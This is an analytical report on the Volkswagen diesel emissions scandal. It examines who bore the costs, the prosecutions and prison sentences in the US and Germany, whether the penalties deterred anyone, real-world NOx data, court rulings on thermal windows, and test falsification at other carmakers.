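Shareholders lost money first. Volkswagen's market value fell by 46 per cent, or $42.5 billion, in the two months after the scandal broke, according to Fortune. Bloomberg Law's total for the eventual bill, €32 billion, converts to $37.2 billion, so investors seem to have estimated it rather well, while also allowing for lost sales and reputation. Adding the two figures would count much of the loss twice, because the shares fell partly in anticipation of the payments.

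In October 2020 Volkswagen's shares were still 35 per cent below their price before the scandal, while the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, had risen by 68 per cent. The fraud cannot explain the whole gap, because much else affected carmakers in those five years, including the pandemic. Later penalties hardly moved the price. The shares rose by 0.1 per cent when Braunschweig prosecutors announced the €1 billion order in 2018, according to CleanTechnica's *German Prosecutors Hit VW With €1 Billion Fine*. Investors had presumably long expected such a penalty.

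The largest losers included the Porsche and Piëch families, who own their stake through the holding company Porsche SE, and the state of Lower Saxony, whose taxpayers shared the loss. Volkswagen cut its dividend for 2015 to a few cents, but for 2019 it paid €4.80 on each ordinary share.

Investors who say Volkswagen told the market about the scandal too late are now suing to get their money back. If they win, the company will pay them out of funds that belong to its present shareholders, and no manager will have to contribute.

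The scandal also hurt employees, although it is difficult to say how much. Volkswagen announced 30,000 job cuts in 2016 as part of an overhaul after the scandal, but it might have cut some of those jobs anyway.

American owners could return their cars at the pre-scandal price, but most European owners have received nothing, according to Euroconsumers' *Litigation case*. Euroconsumers is a party to the dispute, since its member organisations have brought class actions against Volkswagen. In Spain they won €3,000 for each owner in January 2021, about €16 million in all, and Volkswagen appealed. French prosecutors said nearly a million customers had to pay for servicing and repairs after the scandal, Fortune (2025) reported. Volkswagen denies that French customers suffered any harm that entitles them to compensation.

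Managers bore very little of the cost. By January 2017 Volkswagen had dismissed six people for taking part in the misconduct or failing to supervise those who did, suspended eight others and disciplined three more. In 2021 its former chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, agreed to pay the company €11.2 million, and the former head of Audi, Rupert Stadler, agreed to pay €4.1 million. ntv's *Gericht kippt VW-Vergleich mit Ex-Audi-Chef Stadler* (2026) reported that a court in Celle has since declared the Stadler settlement invalid. Together the two sums equal less than 0.05 per cent of the company's bill. The insurers of Volkswagen's directors agreed to pay €270 million, nearly 18 times as much.

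The first premise, that fines left the decision-makers largely untouched, therefore mostly holds. The exceptions are the six people who lost their jobs, any manager who held a lot of Volkswagen shares in September 2015, and perhaps Winterkorn, depending on his wealth.

### Did the fines fail to deter?

Volkswagen's managers do not seem to have expected to pay anything like €33 billion, so their fraud does not necessarily show that the threat of a fine fails to deter. According to Volkswagen, those handling the matter in the summer of 2015 thought the cost would resemble what other carmakers had paid in earlier cases, and considered it manageable. An American law firm had advised the company that regulators had settled similar cases amicably.

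Volkswagen has a motive for saying it expected a manageable cost, because the investors' lawsuits depend partly on whether its managers knew something important enough to affect the share price. The account also fits poorly with the task force's April 2014 warning of a substantial fine for each vehicle. Still, Volkswagen underestimated the cost even after the scandal became public, initially setting aside €6.5 billion, less than a fifth of the eventual total.

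French prosecutors make a more damaging allegation. According to Fortune, they cite a 2021 report by experts who concluded that Volkswagen used the software under a "cost-benefit" strategy "approved by management". Volkswagen contests the charges and says its management board knew nothing about the software until the summer of 2015. If the experts are right, their finding supports the case for fines, because a company that weighed the costs against the benefits might have decided differently had it expected a much larger penalty or a higher chance of getting caught.

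The fraud shows that the penalties Volkswagen's engineers expected in 2006 did not deter them, but it cannot show whether a known threat of €33 billion, or of prison, would have. The fairer test of both punishments is how other carmakers behaved after seeing what happened to Volkswagen.

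## Who was prosecuted in the United States and Germany

Volkswagen's payments cost its managers so little that any serious personal threat had to come from the criminal courts. *U.S. grand jury indicts four Audi managers in VW emissions probe* (Shepardson, 2019) reports that American prosecutors charged 13 people over the fraud. Two of them, the engineer James Liang and the manager Oliver Schmidt, went to prison. German prosecutors have charged about 40 people. Courts in Munich and Braunschweig have convicted seven of them and sentenced two to prison, but both men are appealing and neither has begun his term.

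The second premise holds that prison reached the people who decided to cheat or to hide the cheating.

### James Liang

Liang joined Volkswagen in 1983 and supervised nobody. He was working in the diesel development department in Wolfsburg in 2006, when the department began designing the new engine for the US. The US Department of Justice's *Volkswagen Engineer Sentenced for His Role in Conspiracy to Cheat U.S. Emissions* sets out what he admitted. Volkswagen gave him the task of making the defeat device work by calibrating the software to recognise the speed patterns of the American tests. In May 2008 he moved to California to help launch the cars, and his title at the company's test centre in Oxnard was Leader of Diesel Competence. He attended some of the meetings at which colleagues assured regulators that the cars were legal. After the West Virginia study he helped his colleagues continue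 lying, though he did not order the cheating or the concealment.

In 2016 Liang pleaded guilty to one count of conspiracy to defraud the United States, commit wire fraud (fraud by electronic communication) and break the Clean Air Act, and agreed to help investigators. Prosecutors then asked for no more than three years in prison and a fine of $20,000, according to DW's *Detroit court* (2017).

On 25 August 2017 Judge Sean Cox, who heard both American cases, sentenced Liang to 40 months in prison and fined him $200,000. The prison term was at least four months longer than prosecutors wanted, and the fine was ten times larger. Shepardson and White (2017), in *VW engineer sentenced to 40-month prison term in diesel case*, reported that Cox hoped the punishment would deter other engineers and executives in the car industry from similar schemes. Cox said he had taken Liang's cooperation into account.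 Punishing a cooperating defendant more harshly than prosecutors asked may have frightened engineers at other carmakers, but it also gave anyone already involved in a fraud less reason to come forward.

Liang later transferred to Germany, where he left prison shortly after his return in 2019, according to DW's *US to extradite ex-VW executive to Germany*. He therefore served at most 28 of the 40 months after sentencing, counting from the day of his sentence to the end of 2019.

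### Oliver Schmidt

Schmidt was more senior, though well below the people who ran the company. He had managed the Michigan office that dealt with American environmental regulators, then became a senior aide to Volkswagen's head of engine development. *How VW Paid $25 Billion for ‘Dieselgate’ — and Got Off Easy* (Parloff, 2018) describes him as a mid-level officer earning about $170,000 a year who had only recently been promoted when he joined the cover-up.

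He had no part in designing the software. He said he learned of it in June 2015, three months before the scandal broke, but admitted suspecting it in 2013. That summer he discussed with colleagues how to answer the regulators' questions without revealing the device. In August he travelled to the US and lied to two CARB officials, hoping to get the 2016 models approved. The US Department of Justice's *Volkswagen Senior Manager Sentenced to 84 Months in Prison* confirms that he did this on management's instructions. His lawyers said at least four senior officials had approved his story in advance and told him not to disclose any deliberate cheating. According to the prosecutors, he emailed detailed updates to his boss and ten other senior people. He also misled American investigators and destroyed documents, as Canadian Manufacturing's *Volkswagen senior manager gets 7-year sentence for emissions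 cover up* reported.

American agents arrested Schmidt at Miami airport in January 2017, on his way home from a Christmas holiday in Florida. In August he pleaded guilty to conspiracy and to violating the Clean Air Act, under an agreement that limited his punishment to seven years in prison and a $400,000 fine. Prosecutors asked for all seven years. Schmidt asked for 40 months and said his bosses had coached him to lie, according to IndustryWeek. On 6 December 2017 Judge Cox imposed the maximum, with 60 months for the conspiracy and 24 for the Clean Air Act violation.

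Judge Cox said Schmidt's sentence was meant to serve "general deterrence". Parloff took this to mean that other company officials should learn that following illegal orders is no defence. Cox called Schmidt a key conspirator who saw the cover-up as an "opportunity to shine" and climb the corporate ladder, Fortune (2017) reported. Yet he acknowledged that the people Schmidt had wanted to impress were absent. "Senior management at Volkswagen has not been held accountable," he said, according to Green Car Reports. Parloff saw the sentence as a substitute for punishing people in Germany whom American prosecutors could not reach.

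Cox's explanation fits Coffee's account of a manager whose career prospects pull him away from what is good for the company. It does not explain why seven years in prison did not outweigh a chance to please the board. Schmidt had evidently thought about prosecution. On 27 July 2015 he helped to brief senior managers in Wolfsburg on the trouble in the US, and one of his slides contained the word "Indictment?", according to an FBI agent's affidavit that Parloff cites. Nine days later he met a senior CARB official and hid the device.

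One word on a slide is weak evidence, and it may have referred to an indictment of the company. Schmidt may also have assumed that a German living in Germany had little to fear personally, although his holiday in Florida suggests that he hadn't thought this through. Still, the slide makes it hard to argue that the managers at that meeting concealed the device because they had never thought of criminal charges. By then Volkswagen had been misleading regulators for more than a year, and the threat of prison may have encouraged the managers to continue, as in the earlier example of a manager who has already cheated.

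Schmidt's sentence was more than twice as long as Liang's, even though he took part for about three months and Liang for more than eight years. The court may have treated the cover-up as worse than the cheating, but the two cases differ in too many ways to be sure. Liang cooperated, held a lower rank and pleaded guilty to one count, while Schmidt admitted obstructing justice and pleaded guilty to two.

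Schmidt did not serve his full seven-year sentence either. In July 2020 an American magistrate allowed him to finish it in Germany, according to Automotive News Europe (2020), and he moved there that November. A court in Lüneburg paroled him in January 2021, after he had served about half his sentence, according to Bloomberg (2021). Counting from his arrest, he spent four years in custody, or 57 per cent of the sentence. He would not have left prison until 2022 if he had stayed in the US.

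### Eleven people out of reach

None of the other 11 people charged in the US has stood trial there. Prosecutors indicted five former executives and senior managers in January 2017 and later charged Giovanni Pamio, a manager at Audi. In May 2018 they announced charges against Martin Winterkorn, Volkswagen's chief executive from 2007 until September 2015. The last four, charged in January 2019, were managers in Audi's engine development. According to DW's *Dieselgate* (2019), they were accused of conspiring for nearly ten years to cheat on tests of the three-litre engines.

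Germany does not ordinarily extradite its own citizens to countries outside the European Union, but this protects them only while they are in Germany. Pamio is Italian, so Germany could have extradited him, and in 2018 he was there awaiting a decision. Liang and Schmidt are German, but Liang lived in California, and Schmidt would probably have remained free if he had stayed in Germany over Christmas.

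The two accused whom American officers could arrest on American soil went to prison, and none of the others did. Location determined who was imprisoned, regardless of rank or share of the blame. A manager at a German carmaker could reasonably conclude that he should avoid travelling to the US, but an American manager at an American carmaker could find the sentences much more alarming, because he has no other country to shelter in. Any deterrent effect of the two sentences should therefore be stronger among people who live in the US or need to go there.

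South Korean prosecutors similarly charged eight local Volkswagen and Audi officials, and by early 2018 one was serving an 18-month prison term, according to Parloff. But the decision to install the software had come from Germany.

Winterkorn is the most senior person charged. The US Department of Justice's *Former CEO of Volkswagen AG Charged with Conspiracy and Wire Fraud* lists one count of conspiracy and three of wire fraud. Prosecutors allege that he was told about the cheating twice and chose to continue it. The first time was in May 2014, when a manager responsible for product safety warned in a one-page memo on the West Virginia results that Volkswagen had no good explanation for the emissions and that the authorities would probably look for software that detected emissions tests. A senior executive attached the memo to a cover note addressed to Winterkorn.

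The second was the meeting of 27 July 2015, which Winterkorn chaired. Prosecutors say engineers told him how Volkswagen was deceiving the regulators, what it had and had not disclosed, and what could happen if it was caught. He then allegedly approved a plan for Schmidt to meet California's regulators without revealing the software.

The evidence about the July meeting is stronger than the evidence about the memo, because a cover note addressed to a busy chief executive does not prove that he read the memo. Schmidt's lawyers and the prosecutors gave matching accounts of the meeting, but both had reasons to implicate his superiors. Schmidt wanted a lighter sentence, and the prosecutors wanted to charge those superiors. Winterkorn denies wrongdoing. He told the German parliament in January 2017 that he had not heard the term "defeat device" until the scandal became public.

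American officials presented the indictment as a warning to executives. Scott Pruitt, who then ran the EPA, said it should show that the agency would try to hold corporate officers accountable. But an indictment is a weak threat if it can't lead to a trial, and Winterkorn had not visited the US since the scandal broke. The charges gave him a good reason never to return, but for a rich man in his seventies, staying out of the US is a far lighter penalty than what Schmidt suffered.

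### Audi's former chief executive

German courts could try Winterkorn and nearly every other important figure, but German law gave prosecutors fewer legal tools. According to Parloff, Germany had no equivalent of the American conspiracy offence, no suitable crime of breaking clean air rules, and no law against lying to regulators or investigators. The lies that sent Schmidt to prison in Detroit would not in themselves have been a crime in Germany. German prosecutors also had weaker means of rewarding suspects who gave evidence against others. They therefore built their cases mainly on fraud against car buyers.

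By early 2018 prosecutors in Braunschweig, near Volkswagen's headquarters, were investigating 39 people for fraud, and prosecutors in Munich were investigating 13 at Audi. Volkswagen had shared the findings of its internal investigation with American prosecutors but, according to Parloff, not with the Germans. When the Munich authorities seized material from the law firm that had conducted the internal investigation, Germany's constitutional court temporarily stopped them from examining the material.

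In June 2018 the Munich authorities arrested Rupert Stadler while he was still chief executive of Audi. He was held for about four months, until he won an appeal against his detention, and he lost his job on 2 October, according to Motor Authority. German courts order custody before trial to protect a case, not to punish the suspect, who may be innocent, but that distinction may not matter much for deterrence. Nagin points out that people can lose their standing and livelihood because of an arrest, before any sentence, and this applies very well to Stadler. He was arrested less than three years after the scandal broke, and other chief executives almost certainly heard about it.

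The verdict came five years later, in 2023, when the Munich court found Stadler guilty of fraud and gave him a suspended sentence of one year and nine months, as the Belgian broadcaster BRF reported. He had confessed to stopping the sale of the rigged cars too late. The court convicted him of letting the fraud continue and did not find that he had designed it. It also gave suspended sentences to Wolfgang Hatz, a former head of engine development who later joined Porsche's management board, and to an engineer whom BRF identified only as P. All three had to pay money as a condition of staying free.

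These were the first criminal convictions in Germany over the diesel scandal. A German court can suspend a prison term only if it is no longer than two years, so one extra month can send a defendant to prison. Courts suspended prison terms in the Volkswagen cases under this rule.

### The Braunschweig verdict

The main trial of Volkswagen's own managers began in September 2021, after the pandemic had delayed it several times, and took 175 days in court. On 26 May 2025 the regional court in Braunschweig convicted all four defendants of fraud. It found that each had committed the fraud as a member of a gang, an aggravated form of the offence, from the moment he knew about the software. It put the damage at about €2.1 billion but did not hold all four equally responsible.

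Jens Hadler received the longest sentence, four and a half years. He led the development of diesel engines from 2007 to 2011, according to a news report reposted by teamzr1, a member of a car owners' forum. The judges placed him "at the centre of events", according to dpa-AFX's *Urteil zur Dieselaffäre* (2025), and gave him a longer sentence than the prosecutors had requested. Hanno Jelden, a former head of powertrain electronics, received two years and seven months.

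The other two received suspended sentences. Heinz-Jakob Neusser, who had been the VW brand's board member for development, was the most senior of the four and got the lightest sentence, one year and three months. A former head of department, whom TopAuto's *4 ex-VW managers are going to jail* names as Thorsten D., got one year and ten months.

Prosecutors had sought prison terms of two to four years for three of the four men. The defence had asked for three acquittals and a warning, according to dpa-AFX's *Frühere VW-Manager wegen Dieselskandal zu Haft verurteilt* (2025). Because the court counted each man's guilt from when he learned of the software, a senior manager who found out late could receive a lighter sentence than a subordinate who had known for years. That could explain Neusser's sentence without favouritism towards high rank. Applied this way, the law is also harder on engineers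 than on the executives who set them impossible targets and did not ask how they met them.

Thorsten D. was the first Volkswagen employee to admit the fraud to the American authorities. He was presumably the man who departed from the script at the meeting with CARB on 19 August 2015. Someone in his position today could see his case as a reason to confess, because he stayed out of prison, or as a reason to stay silent, because nearly ten years after telling the truth he received a criminal conviction and a longer sentence than his superior.

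All four men described themselves as scapegoats. The presiding judge, Christian Schütz, rejected their claims of innocence but partly agreed with the complaint, saying that many people had developed the engines in a very hierarchical company and that some who had played key roles were not charged. Prosecutors had dropped other cases in return for payments, and Schütz indicated that his court would probably not have dropped some of them.

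Prosecutors selected four people from a much larger group. If managers at other companies noticed that, they may have concluded that punishment depends on luck, which would make those who feel lucky hard to deter. This selection is a better ground for complaint than Coffee's warning about scapegoats, which does not fit Hadler very well because he ran the department that developed the engines.

Schütz also said that witnesses had deliberately made false or imprecise statements, partly because they had been involved themselves, and that one had lied shamelessly to the court. By November 2026, Braunschweig prosecutors had opened 34 cases over false testimony, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *VW-Dieselskandal*. Some of the concealment that began in 2014 thus seems to have continued in court, by people who had more to fear from the truth than they did at the start.

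### Trials until 2028

Both prison sentences from May 2025 remain on hold while Hadler and Jelden appeal on points of law. Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Prozess zum VW-Dieselskandal verzögert* reported in November 2026 that no decision was in sight. If they win, they may never go to prison.

Winterkorn was a defendant in the same trial until the court separated his case on health grounds before the trial began. His own trial opened in September 2024, and he rejected all criminal responsibility in court. After a few days of hearings, he had an accident. In July 2025 the court provisionally halted the proceedings because he was unfit to stand trial. They could resume if he recovers, but as of November 2026 nobody knew whether or when that would happen.

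Another four trials are now running in parallel in Braunschweig. The second began in November 2025 and the third in April 2026. The fourth was due to open on 2 November 2026, but one of its three defendants did not appear. His lawyers said he was ill, but the judge considered the excuse inadequate. dpa-AFX's *VW-Dieselprozess* (2026) reported that the court issued a warrant for his arrest four days later and then lifted it.

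The fifth trial, probably the last large one, opened on 24 November against six former managers and employees. According to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Abschließender VW-Dieselprozess in Braunschweig begonnen*, prosecutors accuse them of knowing about the illegal software and failing in their duty to stop the production and sale of more than nine million vehicles. The court has scheduled more than 150 dates, the last in December 2028. A verdict then would come 13 years after the scandal broke and 22 years after engineers began work on the software.

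Half of the 18 people accused in the fourth and fifth cases have avoided a public trial. Prosecutors dropped the fourth case against eight of the 11 people originally involved in return for payments. In the fifth, the court ended the case against one of seven people, on conditions, shortly before the trial. One of the nine, according to the newspaper FAZ, is a former head of Volkswagen Group of America, the company's American subsidiary, who paid €48,500. Such a payment ends a case without a finding of guilt.

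Winterkorn, everyone on trial in Braunschweig, and those facing US charges that have not been tested in court are presumed innocent. The four people convicted in 2025 are also presumed innocent until their appeals are over.

### What individuals paid

Schmidt's fine of $400,000 equaled about two years and four months of his salary. Liang's was half as large, though he probably earned less. No senior manager is known to have lost a comparable share of his income.

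Winterkorn's €11.2 million settlement with Volkswagen was the largest personal payment, but it equaled only about nine months of his pay, which Parloff puts at $18.6 million for 2014. His settlement and Stadler's smaller one were civil agreements, not criminal penalties.

Shareholders challenged the settlements. In 2025 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest court for civil and criminal cases, sent the dispute back to the appeal court in Celle. That court later ruled against Stadler's settlement, so it is uncertain how much he will ultimately have to pay.

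Prosecutors charged Herbert Diess, who became Volkswagen's chief executive in 2018, and Hans Dieter Pötsch, the chairman of its supervisory board, with market manipulation, accusing them of failing to warn shareholders about the scandal in time. In 2020 the court ended the case in return for €9 million, which Volkswagen paid. No court found that either man had done anything wrong. As a deterrent, however, the payment had the same weakness that Coffee described in fines on individuals, which is that an employer can cover them.

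### How many went to prison, and who

The table gives the outcome for the best-known defendants. The last column counts from the EPA's notice of September 2015.

| Person | Rank | Outcome by late 2026 | Years from exposure to sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| James Liang | Engineer | 40 months in prison, released in 2019 | 1.9 |
| Oliver Schmidt | Mid-level manager | Seven years in prison, released after four | 2.2 |
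| P. | Engineer at Audi | Suspended sentence | 7.8 |
| Wolfgang Hatz | Head of engine development, later on Porsche's board | Suspended sentence | 7.8 |
| Rupert Stadler | Chief executive of Audi | 1 year 9 months, suspended, after about four months in custody before trial | 7.8 |
| Thorsten D. | Head of department | 1 year 10 months, suspended, under appeal | 9.7 |
| Hanno Jelden | Head of powertrain electronics | 2 years 7 months in prison, under appeal | 9.7 |
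| Jens Hadler | Head of diesel engine development | 4 years 6 months in prison, under appeal | 9.7 |
| Heinz-Jakob Neusser | VW brand's board member for development | 1 year 3 months, suspended, under appeal | 9.7 |
| Herbert Diess | Chief executive of Volkswagen from 2018 | Case ended, Volkswagen paid | No sentence |
| Hans Dieter Pötsch | Chairman of the supervisory board | Case ended, Volkswagen paid | No sentence |
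| Martin Winterkorn | Chief executive of Volkswagen until 2015 | German trial halted, US charges untried | No sentence |

Two of the 13 people charged in the US have served a prison sentence, or 15 per cent. To work out the share for both countries, one has to allow for people who face charges in each. The main German cases involved 41 people: three convicted in Munich, four convicted in Braunschweig, Winterkorn, Diess, Pötsch, and the 31 others who were still awaiting trial in Braunschweig in May 2025. If Winterkorn is the only person on both lists, the total is 53. If all 11 people whom the US could not reach also faced charges in Germany, it is 43. The share who have served a prison sentence is therefore between

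$$\frac{2}{53} \approx 3.8\% \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{2}{43} \approx 4.7\%$$

If Hadler and Jelden lose their appeals, the share of defendants imprisoned will roughly double, to between 7.5 and 9.3 per cent. Including defendants from any smaller German cases would lower these figures, as would including people who knew about the software but were never charged. Those never charged should be counted when assessing deterrence, because a manager considering a fraud does not know whether prosecutors will charge him.

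The certainty of prison was therefore low, even after Volkswagen had confessed and American prosecutors had its internal files. In the earlier hypothetical case, the threat failed to deter a manager who had a one-in-four chance of conviction once investigators had caught the firm. In the Volkswagen case, courts have so far convicted nine people, about one in five or six of those charged, and most of the nine have not gone to prison. Prison looked close to certain only for people within reach of American police.

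The severity of punishment varied just as widely. Schmidt's seven-year sentence was very heavy for a white-collar crime by German standards, and he had joined the fraud only in its last three months. But he and Liang together spent at most about 76 months in prison, an average of less than two months for each person charged in the two countries. That average may be a poor guide to deterrence, because managers elsewhere may well have paid more attention to Schmidt in leg irons than to dozens of cases that ended quietly.

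The American courts were also much faster, sentencing both men within about two years and three months, whereas the first German sentences took almost eight years. Carmakers that cleaned up their engines before 2023 therefore could not have been reacting to a German sentence, but they could have been reacting to the two American ones, to Stadler's arrest or to a general fear of investigation.

The premise that executives were imprisoned fails because the only two people who have served prison sentences were not senior enough. One was an engineer without staff, and the other was a manager who lied on instructions that at least four senior officials had approved. Nobody who ordered the software or the cover-up has yet served a prison sentence. Stadler came closest, spending months in custody awaiting trial, but his eventual sentence was suspended. Hadler would be an exception if his conviction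 stands, though he would enter prison more than a decade after the fraud came to light.

The premise holds more narrowly for engineers and mid-level managers, who had good reason to notice that people like them could go to prison, especially if they lived in the US or travelled there. A fraud of this kind needs their help, but whether the threat of prison was enough to deter it depends on how free they were to refuse. At Volkswagen, a superior overruled the engineers who objected in 2006.

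## What carmakers did after 2015

The evidence for the fourth premise, that carmakers' conduct improved after the scandal, is much stronger for emissions than for honesty. New diesel cars in Europe now emit a small fraction of the NOx that their predecessors did. But several manufacturers kept falsifying tests after Volkswagen confessed, and some were still doing so after American judges sent Liang and Schmidt to prison.

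### Emissions on the road

Most of the measurements come from Europe. The portable analysers that exposed Volkswagen take an hour or more for each car, too slow to survey a whole industry. Remote sensing is much faster. A roadside instrument shines light through the exhaust of each passing car and measures how much the NOx and carbon dioxide absorb, while a camera reads the number plate so that researchers can look up the car's age and emission standard. Each reading captures only a moment of driving, but a few weeks of work can cover 100,000 vehicles, and a car's software has no fixed test pattern to recognise.

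The European limit on NOx from diesel cars fell from 250 milligrams per kilometre under the Euro 4 standard to 180 under Euro 5, then to 80 under Euro 6, which took effect in 2014. Until about 2018, a new model had to meet the limit only in the laboratory. Later versions of Euro 6, called 6d-TEMP and 6d, added a test on public roads.

*Evaluation of real-world vehicle emissions in Brussels* (Bernard, Dallmann and colleagues, 2021) reports readings taken from 130,588 vehicles in autumn 2020. The researchers worked for the TRUE Initiative, a partnership between the FIA Foundation and the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), which had commissioned the West Virginia study. The table compares their results for diesel cars with the legal limits. The last two columns are approximate.

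| Standard | Laboratory limit (mg/km) | Multiple of the limit on the road | NOx on the road (mg/km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euro 4 | 250 | 3 | 750 |
| Euro 5 | 180 | 4 | 720 |
| Euro 6, before on-road tests | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Euro 6d-TEMP | 80 | 1.9 | 150 |
| Euro 6d | 80 | 1.3 | 100 |

Euro 5 cut the emissions limit by 28 per cent but barely changed what the cars emitted. The first Euro 6 cars were cleaner, though they exceeded their limit by a wider margin than any earlier generation. Emissions fell steeply only with the cars that had to pass a test on the road.

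Even those cars emitted more than 80 milligrams, partly because the law allowed it. The European Court of Auditors notes that regulators first proposed a temporary on-road limit of 128 milligrams and then settled on 168. About 17 per cent of the 6d-TEMP diesel families in Brussels still exceeded the on-road limit. Bernard and colleagues concluded that the official road test did not cover typical city driving well enough.

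The scandal alone did not quickly reduce emissions on the streets. TRUE measured more than 180,000 vehicles in Paris in summer 2018, nearly three years after Volkswagen's confession. Euro 6 diesels there still emitted six times the laboratory limit, according to ICCT's *On-road motor vehicle emissions in Paris* (2022).

Ježek Brecelj, Gregorič and colleagues (2025), in *On-road vehicle emissions measurements show a significant reduction in black carbon*, found the same break by a different method. They followed vehicles on Slovenian roads, usually for a minute or two, and sampled the exhaust from behind. Their samples were far smaller, with 66 diesel cars and light vans in 2011, 170 in 2017 and 122 in 2023. The median fell only from 15.4 to 12.6 grams of NOx per kilogram of fuel between 2011 and 2017, and it was still 8.9 in 2023 because old cars stay in use for years. But the median for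 cars subject to on-road tests was 86 per cent lower than for the Euro 6 cars that came just before them.

They also found that the cleanest quarter of diesels improved gradually with each new standard, while the dirtiest quarter did not improve until the on-road tests. That suggests cleaner diesels were feasible well before every manufacturer built them.

More recent surveys found that the newest diesels' emissions were close to those of petrol cars. TU Dresden's *3 Lessons from the diesel emission scandal* (2025) shows this in roadside data from 2013 to 2023, sorted by model year. *Detected or not*, by Yang, Rushton and Tate, analysed 359,502 readings taken in Italy, Poland, the Czech Republic and Switzerland between 2021 and 2023. In several places the newest diesels emitted so little that the readings were hard to distinguish from the instrument's background noise.

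Cars already on the road improved much less. Manufacturers recalled more than 10 million vehicles, but the European Court of Auditors found, from the limited data available, that the recalls had little effect on NOx. ICCT's *10 years after Dieselgate* (2025) estimates that 16 million vehicles with suspicious emissions were still in use in Europe and the UK, and that 11 million had emissions high enough to make an illegal device almost certain. They came from all manufacturers.

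Those estimates depend on a legal assumption. ICCT's *“Suspicious” emission levels were found in at least 77% of tests* (2023) describes high readings as a sign of software that the EU's highest court may now consider illegal. Much of that software worked differently from Volkswagen's original defeat device, and manufacturers maintain that it was lawful.

### Thermal windows

A thermal window is the range of outside temperatures in which a car's emission controls work fully. When the air is colder or hotter, the software feeds less exhaust gas back into the engine, and NOx rises. Manufacturers say this protects the engine from clogging and wear. The European laboratory test was run between 20 and 30 °C, where the controls were fully on, but Europeans do much of their driving in colder weather. A car could therefore emit less NOx in the test than on the road without software that recognised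 the test.

Volkswagen's repair led to the most important ruling. The company had replaced the illegal software in its European cars with an update that, according to Austrian courts, kept NOx within the limit only between 15 and 33 °C. Germany's vehicle regulator had approved the update. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Judgments of the Court in Cases C-128/20* (2022) that such software is in principle a prohibited defeat device, because temperatures below 15 °C are normal in the EU.

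They left a narrow exception. A manufacturer may use a thermal window to avoid an immediate risk of engine damage or an accident, if the risk is serious enough to make driving dangerous and no other technical solution existed when the authorities approved the car. Preventing clogging or ageing does not justify using one. Even a thermal window that meets these conditions is illegal if it operates for most of the year in normal driving, since the exception would then apply more often than the rule.

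Volkswagen replied that its temperature window began at 10 °C, not 15 °C, and that exhaust gas recirculation remained fully active below that. Insurance Journal (2022) reported that the company saw the ruling as confirming its position. A German administrative court disagreed and declared the regulator's approval void in a case brought by the campaign group Environmental Action Germany, according to Clean Energy Wire.

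In March 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled, in a case against Mercedes-Benz, that buyers of cars with illegal devices have a right to compensation, Euronews (2023) reported. *Judgment of the Court in Case C-666/23* (2025) added that official approval does not exempt a manufacturer from liability. National courts may cap the compensation at 15 per cent of the purchase price, or €4,500 on a €30,000 car, as long as this is adequate for the loss.

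It is hard to say whether thermal windows count against the fourth premise. The EU court did not rule on them until 2022, so an engineer who programmed one in 2016 may have thought he was using a legal loophole. If so, Schmidt's sentence gave him little reason to stop. But official approval of a car is weak evidence that its manufacturer was open with the regulator. The court pointed out in 2025 that a regulator can approve a car without agreeing that a device in it is lawful. A manufacturer that kept the regulator from understanding how its window worked would have been much closer to Volkswagen's original fraud.

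### The English group action

In England, the High Court has adopted a much narrower definition of a defeat device. About 1.6 million owners had sued various manufacturers, and the trial of the main legal questions began in October 2025. The court examined 20 sample vehicles from Mercedes-Benz, Ford, Renault, Nissan, Peugeot and Citroën, all built between 2012 and 2017.

The owners argued that software could be a defeat device just by making the emission controls less effective outside the test. The manufacturers replied that it had to detect the test. Lady Justice Cockerill agreed with the manufacturers on 10 July 2026, according to the High Court's summary of the judgment, *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026). Under her definition, a defeat device senses some feature of the test and has the purpose of making the controls work better during it. Both sides accepted that the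 law had not required these cars to meet the laboratory limit on the road, so high road emissions alone did not prove a breach.

The judge dismissed every allegation against Ford, Renault and Nissan, according to the law firm Clifford Chance in *“Dieselgate” Group Litigation* (2026). She found prohibited devices in three of the 20 vehicles, one Mercedes and two Peugeot-Citroën models, according to Leigh Day (2026), a firm that represents owners. The Peugeot-Citroën device was a fuel-injection method used in some Euro 5 cars. The Mercedes device manipulated the coolant temperature. Mercedes removed it through a software update in December 2015, three months after Volkswagen's exposure and 20 months before any judge sent a Volkswagen employee to prison.

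Cockerill declined to follow the EU court's 2022 ruling, which did not bind her because it came after Brexit. She thought its legal reasoning was flawed and that it rested on a factual error by the court that had referred the case. If a higher court preferred a broader definition, she found, more devices would be illegal, including some in cars from each of the lead manufacturers, but most of the allegations would still fail. Some would fail because the software operated only outside normal driving conditions, and others because the owners had not proved that it made the controls less effective.

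The owners did establish that they can sue for damages when a car contains a prohibited device. They asked the court to call off a damages trial listed for 26 October 2026, according to Constable (2026) in *Various Claimants v Mercedes Benz Cars UK Limited and others*. On 8 October Cockerill refused them permission to appeal, according to Claims Journal's *UK Court Refuses Permission to Appeal in Diesel Emissions Suits Against Carmakers* (2026). Their lawyers announced in Leigh Day's *Lawyers to appeal Dieselgate trial judgment* (2026) that they would ask the Court of Appeal directly.

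The same thermal window can therefore be illegal in Germany and legal in England. If Cockerill is right, most of the excess pollution from these manufacturers came from weak rules rather than fraud, and nobody needed to be deterred from breaking the law. If the EU court is right, illegal software was common across the industry, and Volkswagen added more of it to its cars when it was supposed to be repairing them.

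### Other companies that falsified tests

Invented or manipulated test results are better evidence about honesty, because no engineer could mistake faking results for using a legal loophole. The table lists the main cases outside the Volkswagen group, along with the Peugeot-Citroën finding. The last column shows whether the conduct continued after Volkswagen was exposed in September 2015 or after the American prison sentences of August and December 2017.

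| Company and conduct | Period | Came to light | Main corporate penalty | Individuals | Continued after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peugeot-Citroën, fuel injection in some diesels | Euro 5 models, until about 2015 | 2026 judgment | Damages undecided | Civil case | Neither, or only briefly |
| Daimler, software in Mercedes diesels | 2009–2016 | 2018 | €870 million in Germany, about $1.5 billion in the US | No US charges | Exposure |
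| Fiat Chrysler, software in Jeep and Ram diesels | 2014–2016 models | 2017 | $305 million civil, about $300 million criminal | Three employees charged in the US | Exposure |
| Mitsubishi, fuel mileage | About 1991–2016 | 2016 | About ¥480 million | No known charges | Exposure |
| Cummins, software in Ram pickup engines | 2013–2019 models | 2019 | $1.675 billion civil | Civil case | Prison sentences |
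| Hino, emissions and fuel economy | 2003–2022 | 2022 | About $1.6 billion in the US | No known charges | Prison sentences |
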